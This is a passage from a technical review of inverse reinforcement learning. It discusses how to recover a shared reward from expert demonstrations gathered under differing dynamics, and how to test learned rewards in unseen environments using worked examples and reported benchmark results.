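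Σₜ [ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ]

The policy π depends on the reward and on the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, while P describes the real dynamics. The learner starts from dynamics estimated by counting transitions. It then repeatedly computes the expert's policy for the current parameters, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the action values, and takes a gradient step.

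Herman and colleagues tested this on a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the expert had to weigh shortcuts against safer routes. The learner estimated 45 transition parameters and two reward weights, one for the brightness of a square and one for the goal. With few demonstrations, it recovered the dynamics and the policy more accurately than a method that estimated the dynamics first and then the reward. It also predicted the expert's behaviour better on a second satellite image.

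The small number of reward weights probably helped a great deal. If every square could have its own reward, a dislike of the forest would explain the detour just as well as difficult terrain would. The demonstrations also came from a single environment. With several environments, the learner could at least check whether the detours disappear when the forest becomes easier to cross.

### Suboptimal experts and unequal temperatures

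Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their transfer guarantees to experts who are not quite optimal. They compare each expert's behaviour with the optimal behaviour for the true reward, and score both under every reward the learner considers possible. Let ε_mis be the largest difference in score. With K experts, the guaranteed training error then rises from ε̂ to

ε̂ + 2K ε_mis

More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the second term. The transfer bound divides the sum of the two by sin²(θ₂/2), so it magnifies both the sampling error and the experts' mistakes when the environments are similar. In the two-state world, with the other constants fixed, the same ε_mis adds about 130 times as much to the bound at a second principal angle of 1.9 degrees as at 22 degrees.

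Villin and colleagues obtain a similar result for active learning. If the expert does not fit the model, for instance because the learner assumes the wrong temperature, their transfer guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

A wrong temperature that is the same in every environment only rescales the learned reward. But if the temperature differs between environments, the learner can mistake the difference for a preference. Take versions A and B of the two-state world, where action 1 leads to state 1 in A and to state 0 in B. The expert receives reward 1 in state 1. Its temperature is 1 in A and 2 in B, perhaps because the controls in B are unfamiliar. The expert takes the better action 71% of the time in A and only 61% in B.

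Suppose the learner assumes temperature 1 in both versions. Write x for the extra reward in state 1 and y for the extra reward for taking action 1. The log-odds of action 1 are 0.9 in A and −0.45 in B, so

- in A: y + 0.9x = 0.9
- in B: y − 0.9x = −0.45

The solution is x = 0.75 and y = 0.225. This reward explains both sets of demonstrations perfectly, but it understates how much the expert likes state 1 and adds a preference for action 1 that the expert doesn't have. In a new environment where action 1 makes state 0 more likely by 20 percentage points, the true reward favours action 0 by 0.18, but the learned reward favours action 1 by 0.09.

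The learner can treat the ratio of the two temperatures as one more unknown. In larger problems the equations usually determine this ratio, but here every ratio fits the data equally well. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, then y must be zero, and the learner can recover the correct ratio of 2 from the data.

### Experts who misjudge the dynamics

An expert who does not notice that the controls have changed causes a bigger error. The expert takes action 1 about 71% of the time in both versions. The learner assumes that the expert understands the controls, so it solves y + 0.9x = 0.9 and y − 0.9x = 0.9 and gets x = 0 and y = 0.9. It infers that the expert likes action 1 and doesn't care about the state.

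Herman and colleagues allow for this possibility by giving the expert's believed dynamics separate parameters from the real dynamics, but in their experiment they assumed the two were equal. Estimating the beliefs separately creates a new ambiguity. The actions in B fit an expert who likes state 1 and believes the old controls still apply, but they also fit one who likes state 0 and understands the new controls. The transitions don't resolve this, because they show the real dynamics and not the expert's beliefs.

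Letting experts practise before recording them is a simple precaution. If their behaviour still changes from early to late demonstrations under the same dynamics, they may still be learning, and it is best to leave out the early demonstrations. This comparison would not reveal a habit that stays the same throughout, though.

### Rewards that are not quite shared

People who perform the same task may still want different things. One driver may care more about comfort and another about arriving early. A single pooled reward ignores these differences, while learning a separate reward for each person loses the benefit of pooling. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) describes a compromise, a hierarchical model in which each demonstration has its own reward, drawn from a common distribution that the learner also infers.

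For example, suppose the true weight that drivers place on comfort is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a few demonstrations estimate one driver's weight with normally distributed error and a standard error of 1. If the group average is 1 and this driver's estimate is 2, the best combined estimate is 1.2, since most of the difference is probably noise. Ten times as many demonstrations giving the same estimate would raise the combined estimate to about 1.7.

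In the first of two models, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each demonstration its own reward and temperature. The rewards are non-negative and sum to one over the states, so that a stronger preference can't be confused with a lower temperature. The simplest algorithm draws a common distribution, then draws a reward and a temperature for each demonstration from it, and weights the whole draw by how well it fits all the data. Hardly any random draw will fit many demonstrations well at once, so they also propose samplers that move step by step through the plausible values.

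They find it awkward to assume a particular formula for the expert's noise, so their second model starts from a prior on how far the expert falls short of the optimum. The learner first infers which policies the expert may have followed, then gives weight to the rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. For a finite list of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the expected error in the estimated values. With 10,000 sampled policies and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 0.35, while the values can be as large as 10. Their experiments add up the value lost by the learned policies over all tasks, a measure that penalises a single average reward wherever the tasks differ.

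*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) shares rewards across one person's tasks. Each person has a baseline reward, and the reward for each task differs from it mainly in a few important states. Sharing the baseline made the learned rewards more accurate in simulated path planning with few demonstrations per task. Li and Burdick also applied the method to a rehabilitation patient's movements.

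A hierarchical model needs data in which people and environments vary separately. Suppose one expert acts in version A and another in version B, both at temperature 1, and the second likes state 1 half as much as the first does. The second expert takes the better action 61% of the time, the same rate as the expert with temperature 2. Having both experts act in both versions would show whether the difference comes from the person or the environment. If that is impractical, having several experts in each environment would at least show how much people vary.

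### Spurious correlations in pooled data

When experts reach the same goal by different routes, pooling their demonstrations can produce a reward for features of the most common route instead of the goal. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, describe this as a problem of causality. Their model labels each step of a demonstration by whether an expert would take it. Some features of a step, such as whether it brings the agent closer to the goal, cause the label. Others, such as whether it follows one expert's favourite route, correlate with the label only because of who provided the data. Merging the demonstrations under the single label "expert" makes both kinds of feature look useful.

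Their remedy is to keep the sources separate and look for a reward that suits all of them at once. If Lₑ(r) measures how badly reward r explains the demonstrations from source e, the learner minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(r) + κ ( dLₑ(w·r)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

The term in round brackets measures how much the fit to one source would change if the learner made the reward slightly stronger or weaker. It is zero for every source if no such change would improve the fit to any of them. The constant κ sets the weight of the penalty. In the simplest version of the method, the penalty for each source is the squared difference between the expert's average features and those the learned reward predicts.

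When the experts have unequal temperatures, fitting one state-only reward to equally many actions from A and B gives about 0.74 for state 1, which predicts that the expert takes the better action 66% of the time in both versions. A stronger reward would fit A better and a weaker one would fit B better. These effects cancel in the ordinary fit, but the penalty uses their squares, which do not cancel, so the penalty reflects the disagreement. However, the only state-only reward with no penalty gives the states equal value, so a large κ would erase a preference that the expert has in both versions. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can be too conservative and that the best κ depends strongly on the data.

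They list different dynamics, starting states and preferences as possible sources of variation, but their own work considers preferences. In a gridworld, three groups of experts took different routes from the bottom left corner to the top right, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. (The text gives the counts as 40, 10 and 1, but a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3.) Without the penalty, the learned reward mostly traced the observed routes. With it, the reward took all the routes into account and should be easier to reuse if an obstacle blocks one of them. They compared the rewards using pictures and did not measure transfer.

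The experiments on simulated robots do measure transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, then changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy on that reward. The table shows the average true return when the reward was learned with AIRL. The smoothness penalty, a common alternative, limits how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input.

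| Reward used for training | Ant | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL with smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL with causal penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

For the hopper and the half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty helped about as much as the causal one, so the benefit for these robots may come from regularisation in general. The causal penalty did much better on the humanoid. It also had the highest average for the ant, but results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried several penalty weights and reported the best for each robot. Choosing the best weight is harder without knowing the true reward.

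The robot demonstrations also came from a single dynamics and one expert policy per robot, with random noise added to 30% of the actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about pooling across different dynamics. Under a single dynamics, the penalty can't remove a shaping term, because such a term adds the same total reward to every policy. If the sources had different dynamics, a shaping term from one environment would usually worsen the fit in another, and the penalty could then help remove it.

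Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use invariance to copy behaviour without learning a reward. They divide each observation into a part that determines the expert's action and noise, such as the scenery behind a road. The method assumes that only the noise has dynamics that differ between environments. They report that adding an invariance penalty to existing imitation methods generally did not work well enough, and point out that such a penalty ignores how actions affect later states. Their method doesn't apply to the problem in this section, where the dynamics that matter to the expert do change.

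### Checking whether one reward fits

The equations behind the rank condition also test the assumptions. If two environments satisfy the condition, 2|S| − 1 of the |A||S| equations suffice to determine v₁ and v₂ up to the free constant, leaving (|A| − 2)|S| + 1 independent checks (21 with ten states and four actions). If no shared reward fits, the least-squares solution has a large residual, which is the part of the difference in log-probabilities that no choice of v₁ and v₂ can match.

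The algorithm published by Rolland and colleagues already solves this least-squares problem, but it returns the reward without examining the residual. (As printed, it also inverts a matrix that is always singular because of the free constant, so a pseudo-inverse is needed.)

With estimated policies, the residual is never exactly zero. The log-probability of an action that the expert takes 5% of the time has a standard error of about 0.44 after 100 visits to the state, so equations for rare actions should count for less. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the best shared reward with a separate, unrestricted policy for each environment, applies this weighting automatically. If the assumptions hold and there are enough visits to every state, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are checks. With 21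 checks, a value above about 33 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Wrong dynamics, unequal temperatures and different preferences can all cause a large residual, so the residual alone doesn't show which assumption failed. The learner can relax one assumption at a time, for example by estimating a separate temperature for each environment, and check which change removes the residual.

A small residual is weaker evidence, since the fit can absorb any error that looks like a combination of shaping terms from the two environments. With ten states, errors in random directions leave on average about half of their squared size in the residual if there are four actions, but only 5% if there are two. Versions A and B provide only one check, and the expert with unequal temperatures and the one who overlooked the swapped controls both pass it perfectly. Assuming a state-only reward would expose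 both, because no state-only reward fits either expert in both versions.

Testing the learned reward's predictions in a held-out environment can reveal some of the errors that the residual misses. In the original two-state world, where actions have no effect, the true expert chooses each action half the time at any temperature. The reward learned from unequal temperatures predicts action 1 about 56% of the time, and roughly 320 decisions are enough to notice the difference. The reward learned from the expert who overlooked the swapped controls predicts 71%. If that expert understands the new environment, about two dozen decisions will reveal the error. But if the expert acts out of habit there too, the expert's choices will match the prediction and the test will miss the error.

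The learner can also add the third environment to the pool, which provides |S|(|A| − 1) further checks. Holding it out instead has the advantage of testing the reward on its intended task, which is predicting behaviour under dynamics not used in the fit.

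## Testing a learned reward under unseen dynamics

Testing a learned reward in a held-out environment can show whether it predicts an expert's choices, but not how much true reward an agent would lose by pursuing it. In simulation, researchers can measure this loss directly because they set the true reward themselves. They train an agent on the learned reward under new dynamics and add up the true reward it collects.

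### A test protocol

A careful test has seven steps:

1. Create two separate sets of environments with the same task but different dynamics. Collect demonstrations only in the first set, and make all tuning decisions there.
2. Learn a reward, and discard any policy that the method trained along the way.
3. In each environment of the second set, train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward.
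4. Run this policy and measure the true reward J that it collects.
5. Convert J to a score on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained for that environment gets 100.
6. Report the worst score as well as the average, and repeat the procedure with different random seeds.
7. Put two kinds of baseline through the same test: policies that copy the expert, and a reward learned from equally many demonstrations in a single environment.

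The score in step 5 is

100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

A policy trained together with a learned reward can perform well even when the reward is bad, so step 3 requires training a new policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran AIRL with a state-only reward in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. AIRL's own policy had an average return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained on AIRL's reward in the same maze scored −27.3, and one trained after the wall had moved scored −22.7. The learned reward seems to have been reasonable only along the routes that AIRL's own policy took.

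In the version of the two-state world where action 1 leads to state 1, a random policy collects about 5.0, the expert 6.9, and an agent trained on the negated reward 3.1, which gives that agent a score of −100. A score far below zero therefore suggests that the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, not just that it failed to learn. The score becomes unreliable when even an expert does little better than a random policy. In the second environment with β = 0.05, the expert collects only about 0.0015 more than a random policy, so a measurement error of that size changes the score by 100 points.

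Averaging can obscure a few bad failures, so Villin and colleagues ranked methods by their worst result over 1,000 unseen dynamics. With only about ten test environments, the worst result depends heavily on which ones the researchers created, so the lower quartile is steadier. Repeating the whole test also helps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* used new environments, a new train-test split, and new feedback for each of ten seeds.

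Results also depend on how much the dynamics change. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested rewards in randomly generated worlds with 50 states and 4 actions, using 500 test environments whose transition probabilities differed from a base environment by increasing amounts. The loss grew with the size of the change for all three methods, which used chosen environments, random environments and a single fixed environment. A score for one arbitrary amount of change is therefore weak evidence of how a reward will perform under larger changes.

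### Bad rewards and failed training

A low score does not prove that the reward is bad, because the training algorithm may have failed to find a good policy for it. Two further measurements help tell these cases apart.

One check is to train a policy on the true reward in the same environment, with the same algorithm and number of steps. If this policy also does badly, the algorithm can't solve the task, and the test can't be used to judge the learned reward. In the maze used by Gleave and colleagues, training on the true reward gave −5.2 before the wall moved and −6.6 afterwards, so the algorithm could solve both versions. A learned reward might still be harder to optimise than the true one.

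The second measurement addresses this possibility by comparing how much *learned* reward the new policy and the expert's policy for that environment collect. If the expert collects more, a better policy exists and training failed to find it. If the new policy collects more learned reward but less true reward, the learned reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. This comparison needs an expert for every test environment, but so does the score in step 5.

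A learned reward can also score highly despite being wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. In another of their examples, two gridworld rewards have the same best route when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, the best route under one of the rewards is longer and stays away from a cliff. A test without slipping could not distinguish these rewards, so the only protection against such errors is to test in a varied set of environments.

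### Why the distance between rewards can mislead

Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one would avoid training altogether. Ordinary distances, such as the average squared difference, do not work because they count differences in scale and shaping that do not affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that removes these differences. It first subtracts averages over states and actions to cancel any shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state the agent reaches. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

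If the sample covers the transitions that the resulting policies would make, the loss is at most a constant times this distance, whatever the dynamics. But a large distance does not imply a large loss. In the original two-state world, the true reward and its negative have an EPIC distance of 1, the largest possible, yet an agent trained on either loses nothing because actions have no effect there. Gleave and colleagues point out that for this reason no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment.

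A small distance can also mislead if the sample misses important transitions. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with a reward learned from a simulated user's preferences between trajectories. The last column gives the return of a new policy after the wall had moved.

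| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert's actions | Distance, mixture of both | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks like the better reward when judged on random or expert behaviour alone. Only the mixture reaches the remote spot often enough to reveal Mirage's flaw. The expert's demonstrations are the worst sample here, since an expert has no reason to go there.

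EPIC ignores the dynamics by design. The distance proposed in *STARC* (2023) depends on them, as does an earlier one called DARD. This can make a distance more relevant to a particular environment, but researchers then have to compute it for the target dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the approach to samples that contain few of the possible transitions, and also bounds the loss. All these distances need a reference reward, so they complement a test with new policies but can't replace it.

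### A test on continuous control tasks

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran the most informative test of pooled demonstrations on continuous tasks. In one task, an agent moves through a maze and earns a point for each target it reaches, minus a small penalty for its actions. The others use standard simulated robots: Hopper, which has one leg, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Swimmer, a chain of segments that moves through fluid. For each task, they created 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, adding walls to the maze and changing gravity and body features for the robots.

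Each method used 50 demonstrations. For AIRL, GAIL and behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, all 50 came from the unmodified environment. ED-AIRL, DR-AIRL and RIME used ten from each of five environments, or five from each of ten environments for the maze. The first environment was always the unmodified one. ED-AIRL selected the rest by expected regret, while DR-AIRL and RIME selected them at random. ED-AIRL and DR-AIRL fitted a shared reward in the same way, whereas RIME learned a single robust policy instead of a reward.

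The table shows average scores in the test environments, with standard errors, over five runs for the maze and ten for the robots.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL (chosen environments) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| DR-AIRL (random environments) | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| AIRL (one environment) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
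| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

(For behavioural cloning on Hopper, the main results give −6 and the appendix gives 27. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it and the matching score in the demonstration environments are identical to GAIL's on HalfCheetah.)

The reward methods had one advantage over RIME, GAIL and behavioural cloning: they trained a new policy in every test environment, while the other three had to use the policy they had already learned. Retraining is a benefit of learning a reward, but only for someone who can practise in the target environment or simulate it.

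### Having several environments and choosing them well

AIRL uses one environment, DR-AIRL uses several, and ED-AIRL also uses several but chooses them differently. Subtracting AIRL's score from DR-AIRL's therefore estimates the effect of using several environments, and subtracting DR-AIRL's from ED-AIRL's estimates the effect of how they are chosen. The standard errors below assume that runs of different methods are independent.

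| Task | Several environments instead of one | Chosen instead of random environments |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | +1 ± 14 | +18 ± 12 |
| Hopper | +22 ± 6 | −4 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | +24 ± 13 | −5 ± 17 |
| Swimmer | +9 ± 9 | +16 ± 13 |
| Average | +14 ± 6 | +6 ± 6 |

The evidence that using several environments helps is stronger than the evidence that choosing them carefully helps, and the clearest single result is on Hopper. All four differences between chosen and random environments are smaller than two standard errors. These errors reflect only variation between runs on the same ten test environments, so results could differ on other test environments.

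The maze is an apparent exception: in the ten test mazes, training on several random mazes helped no more than training on one. This may be partly due to chance, because in the 20 demonstration mazes AIRL scored 33, DR-AIRL 52 and ED-AIRL 68, although that comparison favours the methods trained on some of those mazes.

Careful choice may have failed to help on Hopper and HalfCheetah for several reasons. If most of the available environments are about equally informative, random choice works nearly as well, as Villin and colleagues found for their uniform sets. ED-AIRL also had few options to choose from, because it considered only five randomly drawn candidates in each round to save computing time. It compared these candidates using AIRL's single-environment rewards, which are unstable.

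In the maze, ED-AIRL consistently avoided two uninformative layouts and a third that closely resembled the unmodified maze. The researchers had deliberately made one of the uninformative layouts useless by disabling the agent, so that every policy behaved alike. DR-AIRL could waste demonstrations on such layouts. Part of ED-AIRL's advantage therefore depends on how many poor environments the list contains, and a person could have removed the most obvious ones by hand.

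The lower quartiles follow a similar pattern to the averages. ED-AIRL scored about 52 or less on a quarter of the test mazes, compared with 30 or less for both DR-AIRL and AIRL. On Hopper, DR-AIRL's lower quartile of 37 beat ED-AIRL's 31, and RIME had the highest at 42. RIME is therefore competitive on Hopper, despite its poor results elsewhere.

### More demonstrations from the same maze

Kleine Buening and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in the maze and measured scores in the demonstration environments. ED-AIRL, which moved to a new layout after every five demonstrations, improved steadily until it levelled off at around 65 after 25 demonstrations. AIRL, which received all its demonstrations in the unmodified maze, did not improve markedly with more of them.

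In the unmodified maze, the expert collected the three targets from right to left, and AIRL learned a high reward for that order. If a wall blocked the rightmost target, this reward penalised the agent for collecting the other two. More demonstrations in the same maze would only have repeated the same order. ED-AIRL's reward favoured no particular order and still encouraged the agent to collect the remaining targets when some were out of reach.

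### Why copying won on Swimmer

On Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130 and GAIL 110, while the best reward method scored 69. The altered environments evidently did not require a new way of swimming, so copying the original expert still worked. The main benefit of a learned reward is that an agent can use it to adapt, and a test can't show this if copied behaviour succeeds. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by moving a barrier across the demonstrated route.

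But this doesn't explain why the learned rewards did worse than copying. The reference score of 100 belongs to experts trained with proximal policy optimisation on the true reward in each test environment. Behavioural cloning of the expert from the unmodified environment scored 130, so those experts were far from optimal. If the new policies received about as much training as those experts, about 30 of the 61 points between behavioural cloning and ED-AIRL would have been lost even with a perfect reward. The other 31 could come from errors in the learned reward or from that reward being harder to optimise.

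A badly tuned discount factor is a likely reason for the weak experts. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) traces the poor results that many papers report for reinforcement learning on the Swimmer robot to this factor. With a suitable value, the standard algorithms worked well. Retraining the reference experts and the new policies with such a value would show how much of the gap is due to the rewards.

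Kleine Buening and colleagues report a fifth task in their appendix, the four-legged Ant, on which the reward methods failed. Under unseen dynamics, ED-AIRL scored −86, DR-AIRL −95 and AIRL −97, compared with 75 for GAIL and 69 for behavioural cloning. The reward methods also scored between −71 and −73 in the demonstration environments, so the change to unseen dynamics was not the main problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that AIRL is known to fail on the standard Ant, and that earlier successes used modified versions of the Ant.

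### What simulated tests leave open

The experts in these experiments are programs trained in each environment to maximise one fixed reward. People may misjudge unfamiliar dynamics, take more care in some environments than in others, or change their minds about what they want. A method that scores well with simulated experts can still handle such behaviour badly.

Researchers also know the true reward in simulation, which lets them train the experts, compute the scores and notice errors. Outside simulation, they usually don't know it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This could catch one method's mistakes, but if all the demonstrations come from one environment, the same ambiguity affects every method, and several may resolve it in the same wrong way.

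Finally, the researchers choose how the dynamics change. In the robot tasks, they altered the same kinds of physical parameters for the demonstrations and the tests. Good results therefore support transfer to further changes of that kind, but not to other changes, such as a worn joint or a delay in the controls. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* states the underlying assumption that training and test environments come from the same distribution.

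### Tests with people and physical robots

Recent experiments fill part of this gap. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that designs environments to learn a person's reward from preferences instead of demonstrations. The method generates hypothetical layouts and shows people pairs of robot trajectories that plausible rewards would rank differently. Twenty-five participants answered six such questions per method in each of two tasks, carrying a cup across a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that they could compare the learned reward with a true one.

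The median correlation between the learned and the true reward was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the streets. Random trajectories in random layouts gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference for the table was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues then ran the learned rewards on physical robots as a demonstration, but they measured accuracy by comparing rewards, not by the robots' performance.

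The ranking was different with simulated users, where random trajectories in random layouts did at least as well as CRED in the street task. These trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to judge. Participants rated the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7 for the random trajectories and 6 for CRED. Simulated users do not have this difficulty, so a method can do well in simulation with questions that real people struggle to answer.

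In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a physical robot arm to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a light bulb. They learned a reward for each task from five demonstrations and reused it without retraining when the positions, camera viewpoint or objects changed. This learned reward was only a potential-shaping term, which guides learning and is designed not to change which policy is best. The actual task reward came from a success signal that the robot also received. The experiment therefore shows that such guidance can transfer, but not that the robot could have learned what the task was from the demonstrations.

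In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), earlier training helped a physical robot learn new but related tasks under the same dynamics. In one of the larger simulated tests, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* pooled 128 agents and changed the dynamics of a recommender system, but all the demonstrations came from one environment.

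We found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which people demonstrate one task under several dynamics and researchers then measure how well the shared reward works on a physical system under new dynamics. If one exists, it is most likely in a study of human driving or of transfer between robots with different bodies.
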